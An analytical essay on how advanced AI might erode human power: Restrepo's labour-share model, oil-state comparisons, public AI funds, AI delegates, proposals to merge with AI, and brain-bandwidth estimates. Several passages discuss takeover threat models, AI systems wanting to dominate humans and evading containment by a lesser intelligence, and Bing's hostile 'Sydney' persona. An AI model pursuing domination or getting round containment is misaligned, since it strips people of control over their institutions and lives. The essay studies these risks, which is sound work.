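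Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and most consumers get their money from work. Firms make coffee because people who want coffee can pay for it. If wages shrink relative to the rest of the economy, firms will increasingly serve whoever has the money, which might be other automated firms. In the milder version, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, so food and housing become unaffordable while entertainment is nearly free.

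Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and customs that compete as they spread from person to person. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates. A small early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting.

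The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. An automated force might carry out such an order. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to write laws and explain them, and might approve laws they couldn't understand.

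The state and the economy can harm each other as easily as they can repair each other. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to shape both law and public opinion. Even a well-meant repair can shift the problem elsewhere. Suppose machines replace most workers and the government pays everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government's payments, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes, so leverage would shift from citizens to the government. If the government also regulated AI-made propaganda to protect citizens, officials would gain influence over what people hear about the government.

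*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection is fair because gradual disempowerment would happen slowly and in public, so voters who lost their jobs early could block data centres or tax them heavily while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI companies would spend their growing wealth on preventing this, and that countries that held back would fall behind. Their argument therefore relies on the same premise about rivalry as the claim that nobody can stop superintelligence, and the evidence for that premise is mixed.

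### Steady wages and a vanishing share

People could lose this kind of power without becoming any poorer. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with AGI, which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power, or "compute". For each kind of work:

work done = human labour + compute / α

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. AGI makes α finite for every job, though it can be very large. Restrepo represents a therapist's human touch with a high α, assuming enough compute could make up for it. He also assumes the supply of compute grows without limit.

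He then distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, which does not. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because if only humans could do an essential job, their labour would become scarcer and more expensive as everything else expanded, until replacing them was worthwhile. Some supplementary work may stay human for good, since the compute needed to replace it is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) says more bluntly that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing.

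In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, the long-run economy follows a short formula:

Y = A(Q + H)

Total wages are A × H, where A is the output from one unit of compute and H is all human labour, measured by the compute needed to replace it. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, is H / (Q + H), where Q is the total supply of compute. If Q grows without limit and H does not, total wages stay the same and the labour share tends to zero.

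Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, they would produce what they used to earn. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must already be contributing, and earning, at least that much.

This seems to contradict the example of the gardener who can earn no more than ten cents a day because a robot is so cheap. If robots pushed everyone's pay that low, gardeners, builders and cooks would do better to trade with one another as they did before. But they would need land and materials, and would have to bid against the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails when such resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand their supply. The result also applies only to total wages,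 so one worker's pay can still drop suddenly when a program can do the last task that only people with that skill could do.

The labour share might take a long time to vanish. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Even with the lower figure for the brain, those computers match only about 100,000 people. He cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make the contribution of human labour negligible. The share would fall much sooner if machines can do a job with far less computation than a brain uses, as they already do in arithmetic.

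### What a strike could withhold

A toy economy based on Restrepo's formula, with A set at 1, shows how workers' bargaining power can collapse while their pay holds steady. People and machines each produce 50 units at first, and then the machines' output rises to 950. Workers earn what they produce, and the government taxes all income at 30 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output from people | 50 | 50 |
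| Output from machines | 50 | 950 |
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total wages | 50 | 50 |
| Labour share | 50% | 5% |
| Output lost in a general strike | One half | One twentieth |
| Tax revenue lost in a general strike | 15 of 30 | 15 of 300 |

Nobody's pay has fallen, but a general strike that used to cut the country's output by half would now cut it by a twentieth, and a government could wait for it to end. The table probably understates the change, because most machines today need people to run them, so a real general strike would stop far more than half of production. Restrepo says that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that nobody would miss them in an AGI world.

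A small group of strikers can sometimes do damage far out of proportion to their wages. Air traffic controllers, for example, can ground every flight in a country. But they can do this because their work is a bottleneck, and Restrepo expects machines to take on that kind of work. A strike by potters or novelists would not force a government to negotiate.

### Where the labour share stands

Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of all income earned in the United States. Including part of what self-employed people earn often raises the figure to around 60 percent.

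Kulveit and colleagues describe that 60 percent share as remarkably stable for over a century. However, ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* describes a long-running shift from wages to capital, in which corporate profits rose from 7 percent of national income in 1980 to 12.1 percent. Most of those years came before modern AI, so AI cannot explain the whole shift.

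Anthropic's economists have modelled what AI might do to the economy by 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that income shifts from workers to investors in every scenario. In the most extreme one, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, GDP is 32 percent larger than it would otherwise be, unemployment is almost 12 percent, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. If total income would otherwise have been 100 dollars, it would be 132, with workers getting 59.40 dollars instead of 60 and the remainder rising from 40 dollars to 72.60. Total labour income barely changes, as in Restrepo's model, but fewer people would be earning it. Peter McCrory, one of the economists, stresses that none of the scenarios is predetermined.

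Other forecasts are much less extreme. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports a survey in which the median economist expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 percent to 61 percent by 2030 and 58.3 percent by 2050, partly because the population is ageing. Under that forecast, well over half of adults would still have or want jobs in 2050, so the country would not have reached the situation that Drago and Laine describe.

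*AI 2040* predicts faster automation, even though its plan delays superintelligence by ten years. Companies would still use AI widely outside the riskiest fields, such as AI research, so the delay would not keep it out of ordinary workplaces. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, the scenario's economic analysis assumes AI will soon be able to replace human workers in research and development. Employment could therefore fall well before superintelligence arrives.

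### The comparison with oil states

Several governments depend on oil for revenue, though none has yet depended on the output of machines. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if much of its government's revenue comes from selling a resource abroad instead of taxing its own people. If such governments neglect their citizens, that is some evidence for the intelligence curse.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Oil wealth was associated with less democracy, even after he controlled for income, religion, region and past type of government. Relying on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. The effect was larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, a new field producing $10 billion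 of oil annually would lower the score by 0.93 points within five years. With an average income of $8,000, the drop would be 0.16 points. Large discoveries had no visible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

One explanation Ross tested was that people who pay no tax may be less inclined to demand a say in government. Adding taxes to his model shrank the effect of oil by 17 percent, so taxation explains at most part of it. He also quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts but rarely demands for democracy. The link between taxation and representation, which the AI argument relies on, is therefore weaker than the slogan "no taxation without representation" suggests.

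Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised a more basic problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing countries with one another can mislead, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and that in many of the tests they became more democratic. Ross also reported, in a footnote to his own paper, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that compares each country only with itself.

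Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep the profits. Latin America remains an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries there were on average more democratic than their neighbours. In a 2013 review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. That is a narrower claim than that oil turns democracies into dictatorships, and it makes the AI comparison more worrying for people who already live under dictators than for everyone else.

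Oil money does not determine how rulers treat their people, either. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to whether rulers face a credible threat of revolt, which leads them to buy off their people with welfare. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

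Norway is often cited as a counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it had been a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press for decades before it found oil, so a country that wants to copy it should build those institutions first, as the United States and Western Europe arguably have.

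Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share out a windfall, but the state still needs its citizens' labour. Oil supplies about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and people still have to run the hospitals and staff the army. Norway is therefore poor evidence about what happens when nobody's labour matters.

The Gulf monarchies may come closer. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work while citizens live well and have little say in government. The foreign workers have even less say, although the economy could not run without them. So being needed does not guarantee power, at least when an employer can send a worker home and hire another. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, since workers gain leverage from their labour only when they are free to organise and withhold it.

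### Owning a share of the machines

If income flows to capital, one remedy is to give everybody some capital. Altman proposed this in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, an American Equity Fund would take 2.5 percent of the market value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of all privately held land, in cash. Every adult would receive a yearly payment in dollars and shares.

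Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would roughly double in ten years. A tax of 2.5 percent on $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman's estimate was lower, at about $13,500, because the tax would reduce the value of the companies and land. An income of $13,500 was slightly above the official American poverty line for a single person in 2021.

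Paying the company tax in shares could slowly change who controls the companies. If citizens kept every share they received, they would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27. However, people without wages would need money to live on, and many would sell their shares to get it, which would probably leave them with little control.

Altman worried about the opposite danger, that voters would keep awarding themselves more money, and suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the tax. An amendment could also stop a government from abolishing the tax, but only if people still had a way to make the government obey the constitution.

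In 2026 OpenAI returned to the idea, proposing a national fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and send the returns to citizens (Fortune, 2026). Such a fund would spread wealth, but whether it also spread power would depend on who voted its shares. If government appointees did, citizens would again depend on their government. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

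*AI 2040* would limit the world's compute and make companies trade permits to use it. The permits would be valuable because they are limited, and according to Windfall Trust the system would capture a large share of the gains from AI. If governments keep that money, they will live on rent from a scarce resource, as rentier states do. Kokotajlo and colleagues do warn that even if AI companies align their systems, a tiny group could control the world's only army of superintelligences. Their plan lets dozens of companies around the world catch up, partly to prevent this.

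Owning capital has not always protected people from losing power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Altman's fund would partly avoid their mistake because it would acquire shares in new large companies every year. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes AI to pay its citizens may fall behind one that does not.

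Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) argue that because AI's economic effects are so uncertain, policies that work in many scenarios are especially valuable. A broadly owned fund seems to be one such policy. If AI turns out to be less important than people expect, the fund does little harm. If AI does replace most labour, people will be glad they demanded a share while strikes still gave them bargaining power.

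### Votes and laws that outlast their basis

Pensioners are a problem for the argument from need. They do little paid work and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Children and people with severe disabilities cannot threaten anyone's revenue, and democracies still pay for their care. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are also strong forces, but think incentives tend to outweigh them in the long run.

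But pensioners also have working relatives, and workers who expect to grow old have their own reasons to protect pensions. If everyone were in effect a pensioner, people would have only their votes, because there would be no large group of workers whose labour was needed to take their side.

A vote counts because officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. If machines replace those people, the effect of a vote will depend on whose orders the machines follow. Designers could build them to refuse unlawful orders more reliably than human soldiers do, in which case the law might be safer than it is now. If the machines obey only whoever operates them, a court will be unable to enforce a ruling unless the operator agrees.

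Formal powers can also survive long after anyone can use them. British monarchs still have the right to refuse a bill that Parliament has passed, but the last to do so was Queen Anne in 1708. The royal family has kept its palaces and a generous income. Citizens could end up in a similar position, still voting in elections that have become ceremonial.

### Agents that speak for their users

Another proposal is to give people their own AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that faithfully represent a person's interests and can keep pace with automated firms and agencies. Drago and Laine want AI under the direct control of individual users, so that everyone controls part of the AI economy.

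An AI delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight and explain which clause would cut its user's income. Slow organising has always weakened large groups, but millions of delegates might agree on a boycott or a voting pact in an afternoon. All of this assumes that users can tell whether a delegate really represents them, which gets harder the more they rely on it.

Negotiators need something to offer or withhold. Even a brilliant lawyer can't win a strike for workers nobody needs, and an AI delegate would have as little to bargain with if its user had no job, no shares and a vote that officials could ignore. Delegates would therefore add most to the power of people who still have some.

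The proposal also depends on who owns the computers that the delegates run on. If the companies they bargain with own them, those companies could slow the delegates down, change their instructions or switch them off. People would be safer if they or a public body owned the computers, which again means owning some of the machines.

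## What merging with AI means, and why it is said to keep humans in control

An AI delegate would negotiate for its user but remain separate from them, so the user would always have to wonder whether it was acting in their interest. Merging is supposed to remove that doubt by making the AI part of the person. Its advocates mean very different things by merging, ranging from habits that are already common to operations that nobody knows how to perform.

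### Six kinds of merger

From the loosest to the closest, the main kinds are:

| Kind of merger | What joins the person to the machine | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily reliance on a chatbot | Typing and talking | Yes |
| Human-AI team | A task that they divide between them | Yes |
| Implant | A device that reads brain signals or sends them | Yes, for some patients |
| Extra layers of thought | A link from the neocortex to computers in the cloud | No |
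| Gradual replacement | Artificial parts that take over from brain tissue bit by bit | No |
| Uploading | A program that copies the whole brain | No |

Altman counts relying on a chatbot as a form of merging. In "The Merge" he wrote that people could plug electrodes into their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Similarly, Axios quotes Musk as saying that phones, computers and watches already form a third layer on top of people's natural thinking.

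In a team, the person and the machine each do what they are better at. *GPT is all you need* calls this hybrid intelligence and proposes that human-level general intelligence might come from lasting partnerships between people and machines rather than from machines alone. It cites earlier work arguing that such teams can outperform either partner. A team can outperform the machine alone only while the human contributes something the machine lacks.

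Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine article on Neuralink describes the company's first human implant. In January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a piece of skull from Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident. A robot then sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons, and the device sends them wirelessly to a computer, so Arbaugh can move a cursor by thinking about moving it. Musk also wants to send information into the brain. Doctors already stimulate the brain with electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, but no implant can put a fact or an idea into anyone's head.

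Kurzweil's extra layers of neocortex would run on remote computers. He points out that human neurons work at several hundred cycles a second and digital circuits at several billion, and he expects the new layers to allow far more abstract thought. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay by the blogger Tim Urban, describes four levels of access to the cloud that Urban worked out with Ramez Naam. At the lowest level, the answer to a question would appear as text in the mind's eye. At the second, the person would know the answer a second later. At the third, people could not tell whether a fact had come from the cloud or their own memory. At the highest, someone could download *Moby Dick* and have opinions about it, which Naam thinks will take a very long time if it ever happens.

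The third level would make mistakes hard to catch, because someone who cannot tell which memories came from a company's computers cannot check those memories more carefully than the rest.

Gradual replacement would go beyond adding to the brain. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil predicts that nanotechnology will let people rebuild their bodies and brains "molecule by molecule". Moravec described a surgical version earlier, in *Mind Children*, in which a robot surgeon simulates a thin layer of an awake patient's brain and lets the patient switch between the simulation and the living tissue. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer.

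Uploading would reach the same result by copying the whole brain. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and even a complete wiring diagram of it would not be a working mind. An uploaded person would be a human mind on faster hardware, not a human joined to an AI, and a machine designed from scratch might still be more intelligent.

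### Licklider's passing phase

The best-known early account of a thinking partnership with computers is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist whose later work at the US Defense Department helped bring about the internet. He compared the partnership to the one between the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which depend on each other to survive.

His evidence came from tracking his own work in 1957. About 85 percent of the time he was supposedly thinking went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting six experiments on the intelligibility of speech into comparable form, then saw what he wanted to know within seconds. He was also embarrassed to notice that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable. A computer could do that clerical work while he watched and changed his mind.

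Licklider gave people the job of setting goals, forming hypotheses and judging results. He contrasted this with partly automated systems in which the remaining workers mainly did what engineers had failed to automate. But he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen years of use might be ten or five hundred.

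Licklider's interim has lasted much longer than fifteen years, and people still give most AI systems their goals. But in mathematics, AI already produces proofs faster than people can read them, so people are doing a smaller share of the thinking. Licklider put people in charge because of what computers could not do in 1960, and he gave no reason why working closely with a computer would keep them in charge once it could do more.

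### When a tool becomes part of a mind

Licklider thought of the person and the computer as two separate organisms, but the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of the mind. In *The extended mind* (1998), they discuss the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, so players often use the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape just as quickly, most people would call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that turning it with the button is also part of the player's thinking, because a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it.

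Their most famous example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she consulted her memory. They pick out four features that make his case convincing:

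1. He rarely acts without the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

A chatbot can have the first three features for someone who uses it constantly and trusts it. It usually lacks the fourth, because it produces sentences its user has never seen, whereas Otto wrote his own notes. Clark and Chalmers were not sure the fourth was necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably lack several of the features except for someone unusually reliant on computers and trusting, a description that fits many more people now.

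Clark has since extended the idea to generative AI. His 2025 paper *Extending Minds with Generative AI* argues that humans are by nature builders of hybrid thinking systems. In an interview quoted by the education researcher Stephen Downes, he said he expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI. New Scientist reports that he also worries about what happens if a power cut or cyberattack takes these services away.

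The same article describes an experiment relevant to a question Clark and Chalmers left open: whether Otto believes what is written in his notebook after someone has tampered with it. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada gave volunteers a list of words to memorise and let them type it out as an aid. When the researchers slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been on the list all along.

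If Clark and Chalmers are right, whether a tool is part of someone's mind depends more on how much they trust and rely on it than on whether it is connected to their brain. A chatbot that someone consults about everything might be more a part of their mind than an implant that only moves a cursor. But merging with an AI would then be a weaker protection than it sounds, because the AI could still have interests of its own. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can be part of one's mind too, and suggest that an accountant could hold some of a client's beliefs, but an accountant in that position could still embezzle from the client.

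### The case for merger, premise by premise

Altman, Kurzweil and Musk each supply part of the argument that merger would keep humans in control. In its strongest form, it runs:

1. If humans and superintelligent machines stay separate, they will compete to be dominant, and humans will probably lose. (Altman)
2. A human and an AI that have joined form one system with one set of interests. (Kurzweil)
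3. In that system, the human part supplies the aims and the machine part works out how to achieve them. (Musk)
4. Human aims will therefore prevail, however intelligent the machine part becomes.

Altman based the first premise on the general claim that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it. Musk seems to agree about the stakes. According to Project Syndicate's *Do You Want to Be a Cyborg?*, he sees enhancing human intelligence as the only alternative to elimination by superintelligent machines. The first premise assumes that the machines would want to dominate. This is plausible if power helps with almost any goal, but less so for a machine whose designers had made it want to be corrected.

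Musk's argument for the third premise is more original. He divides the brain into a limbic system, which produces emotions and urges, and a cortex, which reasons and plans. The quotation website organism.earth records him saying in 2018 that the cortex mostly works to keep the limbic system happy, though people may think their reasoning part is in charge. AI would become a third layer and serve the other two. Neuroscientists would call this a simplification, but it does answer Wiener, who thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. In Musk's account, the more intelligent part of everyone's brain already serves a simpler part.

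The cortex does not reliably serve the limbic system, however. People diet, use contraception and get up at five in the morning to run, all against strong urges. The two brain systems also evolved together and die together, while a company's software could outlive its user and serve many others.

Another difficulty in Urban's essay is that a device able to reduce cravings could change the wants that the third layer is supposed to serve. Urban describes someone eating a ninth sweet in a row because the limbic system wrongly expects a food shortage, and he looks forward to brain interfaces that would help the cortex override such impulses. Naam imagines telling a digital assistant to turn down his sugar cravings. A read-only implant would avoid this problem, but it would not provide the two-way connection that Musk and Kurzweil want.

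The argument depends most on the second premise. If the machine part had interests of its own, the contest between two species would continue inside one person, and nothing would guarantee that the human part set the aims. Kurzweil accepts the premise mainly because he expects AI to be so deeply embedded in people's bodies and brains that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, asks, "But which of us?" He expects the answer to be the wealthy and powerful first, and everyone else later if the wealthy and powerful allow it. He adds that one could defend unregulated nuclear weapons in the same way, since "us" also includes the people who build and control them.

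Two things can be joined and still have different interests. Even Licklider's fig and wasp are partly rivals, because wasp larvae grow in flowers that could otherwise have produced seeds. Neither can ruin the other without harming itself, because each needs the other, but a machine that no longer needed its human partner would not have that reason to hold back.

Hibbard quotes Kurzweil as writing that no purely technical strategy can contain a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence will always get around measures that a lesser one devised. Kurzweil also expects the machine portion of a merged mind to dwarf the biological portion. His reasoning therefore implies that the biological portion could not restrain the machine portion if their aims diverged, so human control would depend on their aims staying the same.

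Hibbard proposes designing the greater intelligence so that it does not want to get around the measures. This is the alignment problem, which merger was supposed to avoid. Engineers who could solve it for the machine part of a person could probably also solve it for a separate machine.

Merger might still help with alignment. Wiener thought people lost control of machines when they learned too late what the machines were doing, and a close connection could shorten the delay. It could also give a machine better information about what its user wants. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot write it down, and that AI systems could use it too if they had access to brain data. This is a reasonable case for a better interface, but it does not show that a machine with that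 information would use it as the person wished.

### Joining a machine and commanding it

People who present merger as a form of control often treat becoming one with a machine and commanding it as the same thing. Either can happen without the other:

| | The person is in command | The person is not in command |
|---|---|---|
| **Closely joined** | Arbaugh moves a cursor with his implant | Someone can't stop scrolling through a social media feed |
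| **Not joined** | A factory worker can switch off a robot arm | A borrower learns that a bank's software has refused a loan |

Altman argued that the merge had already begun, and his examples show machines influencing people. He wrote that phones control people, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He found the algorithms very hard to resist, and became "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to stop. He added that the algorithms pursue whatever goals their creators give them, so on his account the aims in the present merger come largely from technology companies.

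"The Merge" does not promise that people will be in command. Altman called merger "probably our best-case scenario" and hoped for a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being. A person and a machine could be such a team even if the machine made the decisions, as a kind trustee does for a rich ward. The essay argues for merger as a way to avoid a fight, and people who cite merger as a means of controlling superintelligence need a further argument that the essay does not contain.

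Supporters could reply that phones are a poor guide to brain implants, because companies design feeds to hold people's attention, whereas an interface could give people a better way to issue instructions. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which explains why the company invested in a brain-computer interface start-up, argues similarly that each more direct way of expressing intent has made technology more powerful and useful. But it also predicts that the interfaces will rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals, so an AI would have to work out what a person wanted before a machine could carry it out.

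Ball goes further and suggests that an AI with enough brain data might express its user's desires better than the user can. He imagines it turning half-formed ideas into a finished essay within seconds. Many people would welcome that, but a user who had not yet worked out what to say would have trouble judging whether the essay expressed what they meant, and might approve it out of habit, like the minister who signs orders she can't understand. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) examines this kind of influence in writing and drawing, where AI can take part in forming an intention as well as carrying it out. The paper discusses the risks of unequal power and of people feeling that their work is no longer their own.

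### The companies built on the idea

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. Axios quotes him describing its long-term aim as "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" that would stop governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence in purely digital form. He wants citizens to share control of this intelligence, as well as humans to control machines, though the implants would also come from a corporation. Musk told Urban that he had ruled out genetic engineering because a child takes twenty years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time". In 2017 he thought people without disabilities would be able to use the technology in about eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027, but Neuralink's implants are still for patients.

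Merge Labs, named after the idea of merging with AI, announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that OpenAI led the round. The other investors included Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the video game company Valve. OpenAI will also help build Merge Labs' AI models. Altman is one of six co-founders, in a personal capacity, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites an earlier report that he would not invest his own money. So the head of a leading AI company also has a part in building the device that would connect people to AI.

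Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound instead of putting electrodes into brain tissue, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, while the most ambitious current implants reach only a few millimetres. Special proteins would attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect. The company has not explained how it would get the proteins into the brain. Gene therapy is the likely method, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

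Explaining why he started the company, Blania told Core Memory that such a device is as important as AGI itself because it would make the technology meaningful to people and widen their experience of the world. OpenAI says the company's mission is to maximise "human ability, agency, and experience". Agency is close to control of oneself, but neither he nor OpenAI describes the interface as a way to stop a superintelligence.

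Kurzweil joined a smaller company, Subsense, as a product and vision adviser in September 2026. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), users would inhale charged nanoparticles like a nasal spray. Magnetic coils in a cap would then control the particles in the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up, and the company has little time to meet Kurzweil's schedule for the 2030s. At the event he complained that smartphones slow down people's access to AI, but a direct connection would solve that problem only if the phone, rather than the brain, causes the delay.

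## Whether a connected human could keep up with the machine

Musk, like Kurzweil, blames the device for the delay. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, reports that he argued in 2017 that people would have to connect their brains to technology to keep up with AI, or else end up useless, "like a pet". In his view people fall behind because of low bandwidth, the amount of information that a connection carries each second. The argument runs:

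1. People think much faster than they can type or speak.
2. Computers can exchange information enormously faster than that.
3. So the slow link between brain and computer is what prevents people from working closely with AI.
4. A fast enough link would let them keep up.

In 2018 Elon Musk said, "You just can't communicate through your fingers." In a 2024 podcast he said that talking to a person would be like talking to a tree for a machine that communicates at trillions of bits a second.

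Nobody disputes the second premise. The first is much less certain, because people can feel that their thoughts are racing without getting through many of them.

### Ten bits per second

The best-known test of the first premise comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which estimates that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, one player usually needs a few seconds to think of a thing, and a good guesser can then identify it from about a million possibilities with 20 such answers. Those 20 bits over a few seconds also work out to 10 bits per second or less.

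To measure the rate for a task, Zheng and Meister work out how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

A character of English carries only about one bit because readers can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters. How hard they hit the keys doesn't count because it doesn't change the text.

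Slow fingers could explain this result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that hardly involve movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a champion who memorised one in 5.5 seconds took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. He needed about as long to turn the cube as to study it, which suggests that his hands did not limit his speed.

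| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly everything the senses collect. Zheng and Meister do not know why so little gets through. One possibility they discuss is that brains evolved to steer animals towards food, and an animal can be in only one place at a time. People still follow one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, though a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage.

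Zheng and Meister call the belief that people think much faster than they speak "the Musk illusion". They say it arises because a person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to do all of them. They predict that if Musk connected his brain to a computer, he would communicate with it at about 10 bits a second, which he could already do with a telephone.

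### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But for conscious tasks he found the argument "pretty airtight".

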